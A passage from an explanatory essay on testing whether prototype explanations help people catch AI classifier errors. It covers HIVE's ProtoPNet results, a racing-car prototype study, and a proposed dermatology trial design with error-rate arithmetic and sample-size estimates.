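Here a is the model's accuracy, f is the share of its right answers that the person wrongly rejects, and h is the share of its wrong answers that the person catches. Suppose the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If a doctor catches 40 of the 100 errors and wrongly rejects 18 right answers, the team is right in 922 cases. If the doctor instead rejects 45 right answers, the team is right in only 895, which is worse than the model alone. In this example, raising f by one percentage point loses nine right answers, while raising h by one point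 gains only one.

Studies of human-AI teams have also tested explanations that show similar training images. A nearest-neighbour explanation shows whole images and leaves the user to find the resemblance. A patch-correspondence explanation also marks which parts match, so it looks more like ProtoPNet's display. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) claims in its title that such explanations make teams more accurate. A reader who wants to apply that claim to a hospital needs f and h separately, because accuracy could rise if users catch more errors or if they reject fewer right answers, and only the first helps the patients whom the model misdiagnoses.

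### Predicting when a car will fail

A more recent study, *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), included the comparison that HIVE lacked. It used a program that drives a simulated racing car. Vamshi and Yang selected the program's prototypes automatically instead of having people choose them, with one training situation for each action, such as braking or turning left.

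One group of 25 people saw these prototypes. Another 25 read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups looked at the same 20 situations and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. The car drove safely in the ten situations from the familiar track and failed in the other ten, which contained new types of road and red obstacles.

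The two groups gave similar ratings for the familiar situations. For the new ones, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the group with prototypes gave more accurate ratings. The prototypes did not increase people's overall reported confidence. The benefit was that people became more doubtful when they had reason to be, which a survey of confidence alone would not have shown.

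The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 25 people. If participants' average ratings varied with a standard deviation of one point, a gap between the groups of up to about 0.6 points could be due to chance.

Every new situation in the test was unsafe, and every familiar one was safe. People who had seen pictures of the ordinary track could therefore predict trouble when they noticed a red obstacle that wasn't in those pictures. This is a sensible way to use prototypes, because they show the kind of situation the program learned from. But it would not help with a failure on a familiar road, and a melanoma that a network misses may look much like those in its training data. The control group saw no training situations, so ordinary pictures of the track might have worked just as well as the prototypes.

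None of these studies tested whether prototypes help clinicians catch wrong diagnoses. The radiologists who found more lung lesions with saliency maps were using a different kind of explanation. According to Elhadri and colleagues, researchers consider testing with domain experts on real tasks the best way to assess explanations, but rarely do it because of the cost and effort. There is no agreed method for evaluating prototype explanations, so developers can easily choose a test that suits their own model.

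### A fair test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether prototypes help dermatologists catch a lesion classifier's errors. If the test uses ordinary cases and the classifier is 90% accurate, a doctor who accepts every answer will score 90%. The table compares this doctor with two others. The second accepts and rejects answers at the same rates as HIVE's participants did with ProtoPNet, and the third is a more skilful doctor whose rates are invented.

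| Doctor | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Score if 90% are right | Score if half are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Judges like HIVE's participants | 73.2% | 46.4% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Skilful reader | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |

On ordinary cases, the doctor who catches no errors scores almost 20 points higher than the one who catches nearly half of them. The skilful reader catches 60 of every 100 errors but scores only 1.5 points higher than the doctor who never looks at the explanation. If the test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accepting everything scores 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers should not tell the doctors that the answers are evenly split, and should report the two rates separately as well as the combined score.

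A control group should see the same lesions with only the classifier's answer. HIVE's reason for leaving out such a group does not apply here, because the words "malignant" and "benign" can stay visible. A third group could see the usual display filled with random training patches of the predicted class. If that group caught as many errors as the prototype group, the actual matches would not have helped people catch errors.

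All the doctors should record their own diagnosis before they see the classifier's. The researchers can then count how often a doctor corrects a mistake after seeing the explanation, and how often a doctor who was right at first switches to a wrong answer.

To test whether doctors notice bad reasons as well as wrong answers, the researchers can train one classifier on images in which rulers appear only beside malignant lesions, and another on images without this pattern. They should then edit images to confirm that only the first classifier depends on rulers. The test cases should include malignant and benign lesions, each with and without a ruler. After a series of cases, the doctors, who should not be told about the rulers beforehand, state what they think the classifier relies on and whether they would approve it for use. The second classifier is needed because some doctors may suspect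 the ruler even when the classifier ignores it, just as saliency maps in Adebayo's tests highlighted a tag that the network ignored.

The number of doctors a test needs depends on how much they differ in the share of errors they catch. Among the 50 people who judged ProtoPNet's wrong decisions in HIVE, the share of those decisions that each person rejected had a standard deviation of 35.9 percentage points. With that much variation, a test would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement. With 25 per group, the improvement would have to be almost 30 points for the same chance of detection.

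Few hospitals could recruit 200 dermatologists, let alone 200 for each group. Giving every doctor more cases would probably reduce the variation. Each doctor could also judge half of the cases with prototypes and half without, so that the researchers can compare the same doctor's judgments under both conditions. Half of the doctors should start with prototypes and half without, because people may improve with practice or get tired. The question about rulers still requires separate groups, because a doctor who has noticed the ruler once will keep looking for it.

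A good result would justify a second trial with the classifier's real error rate, because doctors may check less carefully when the classifier is wrong in one case out of ten than when it is wrong in half of them.
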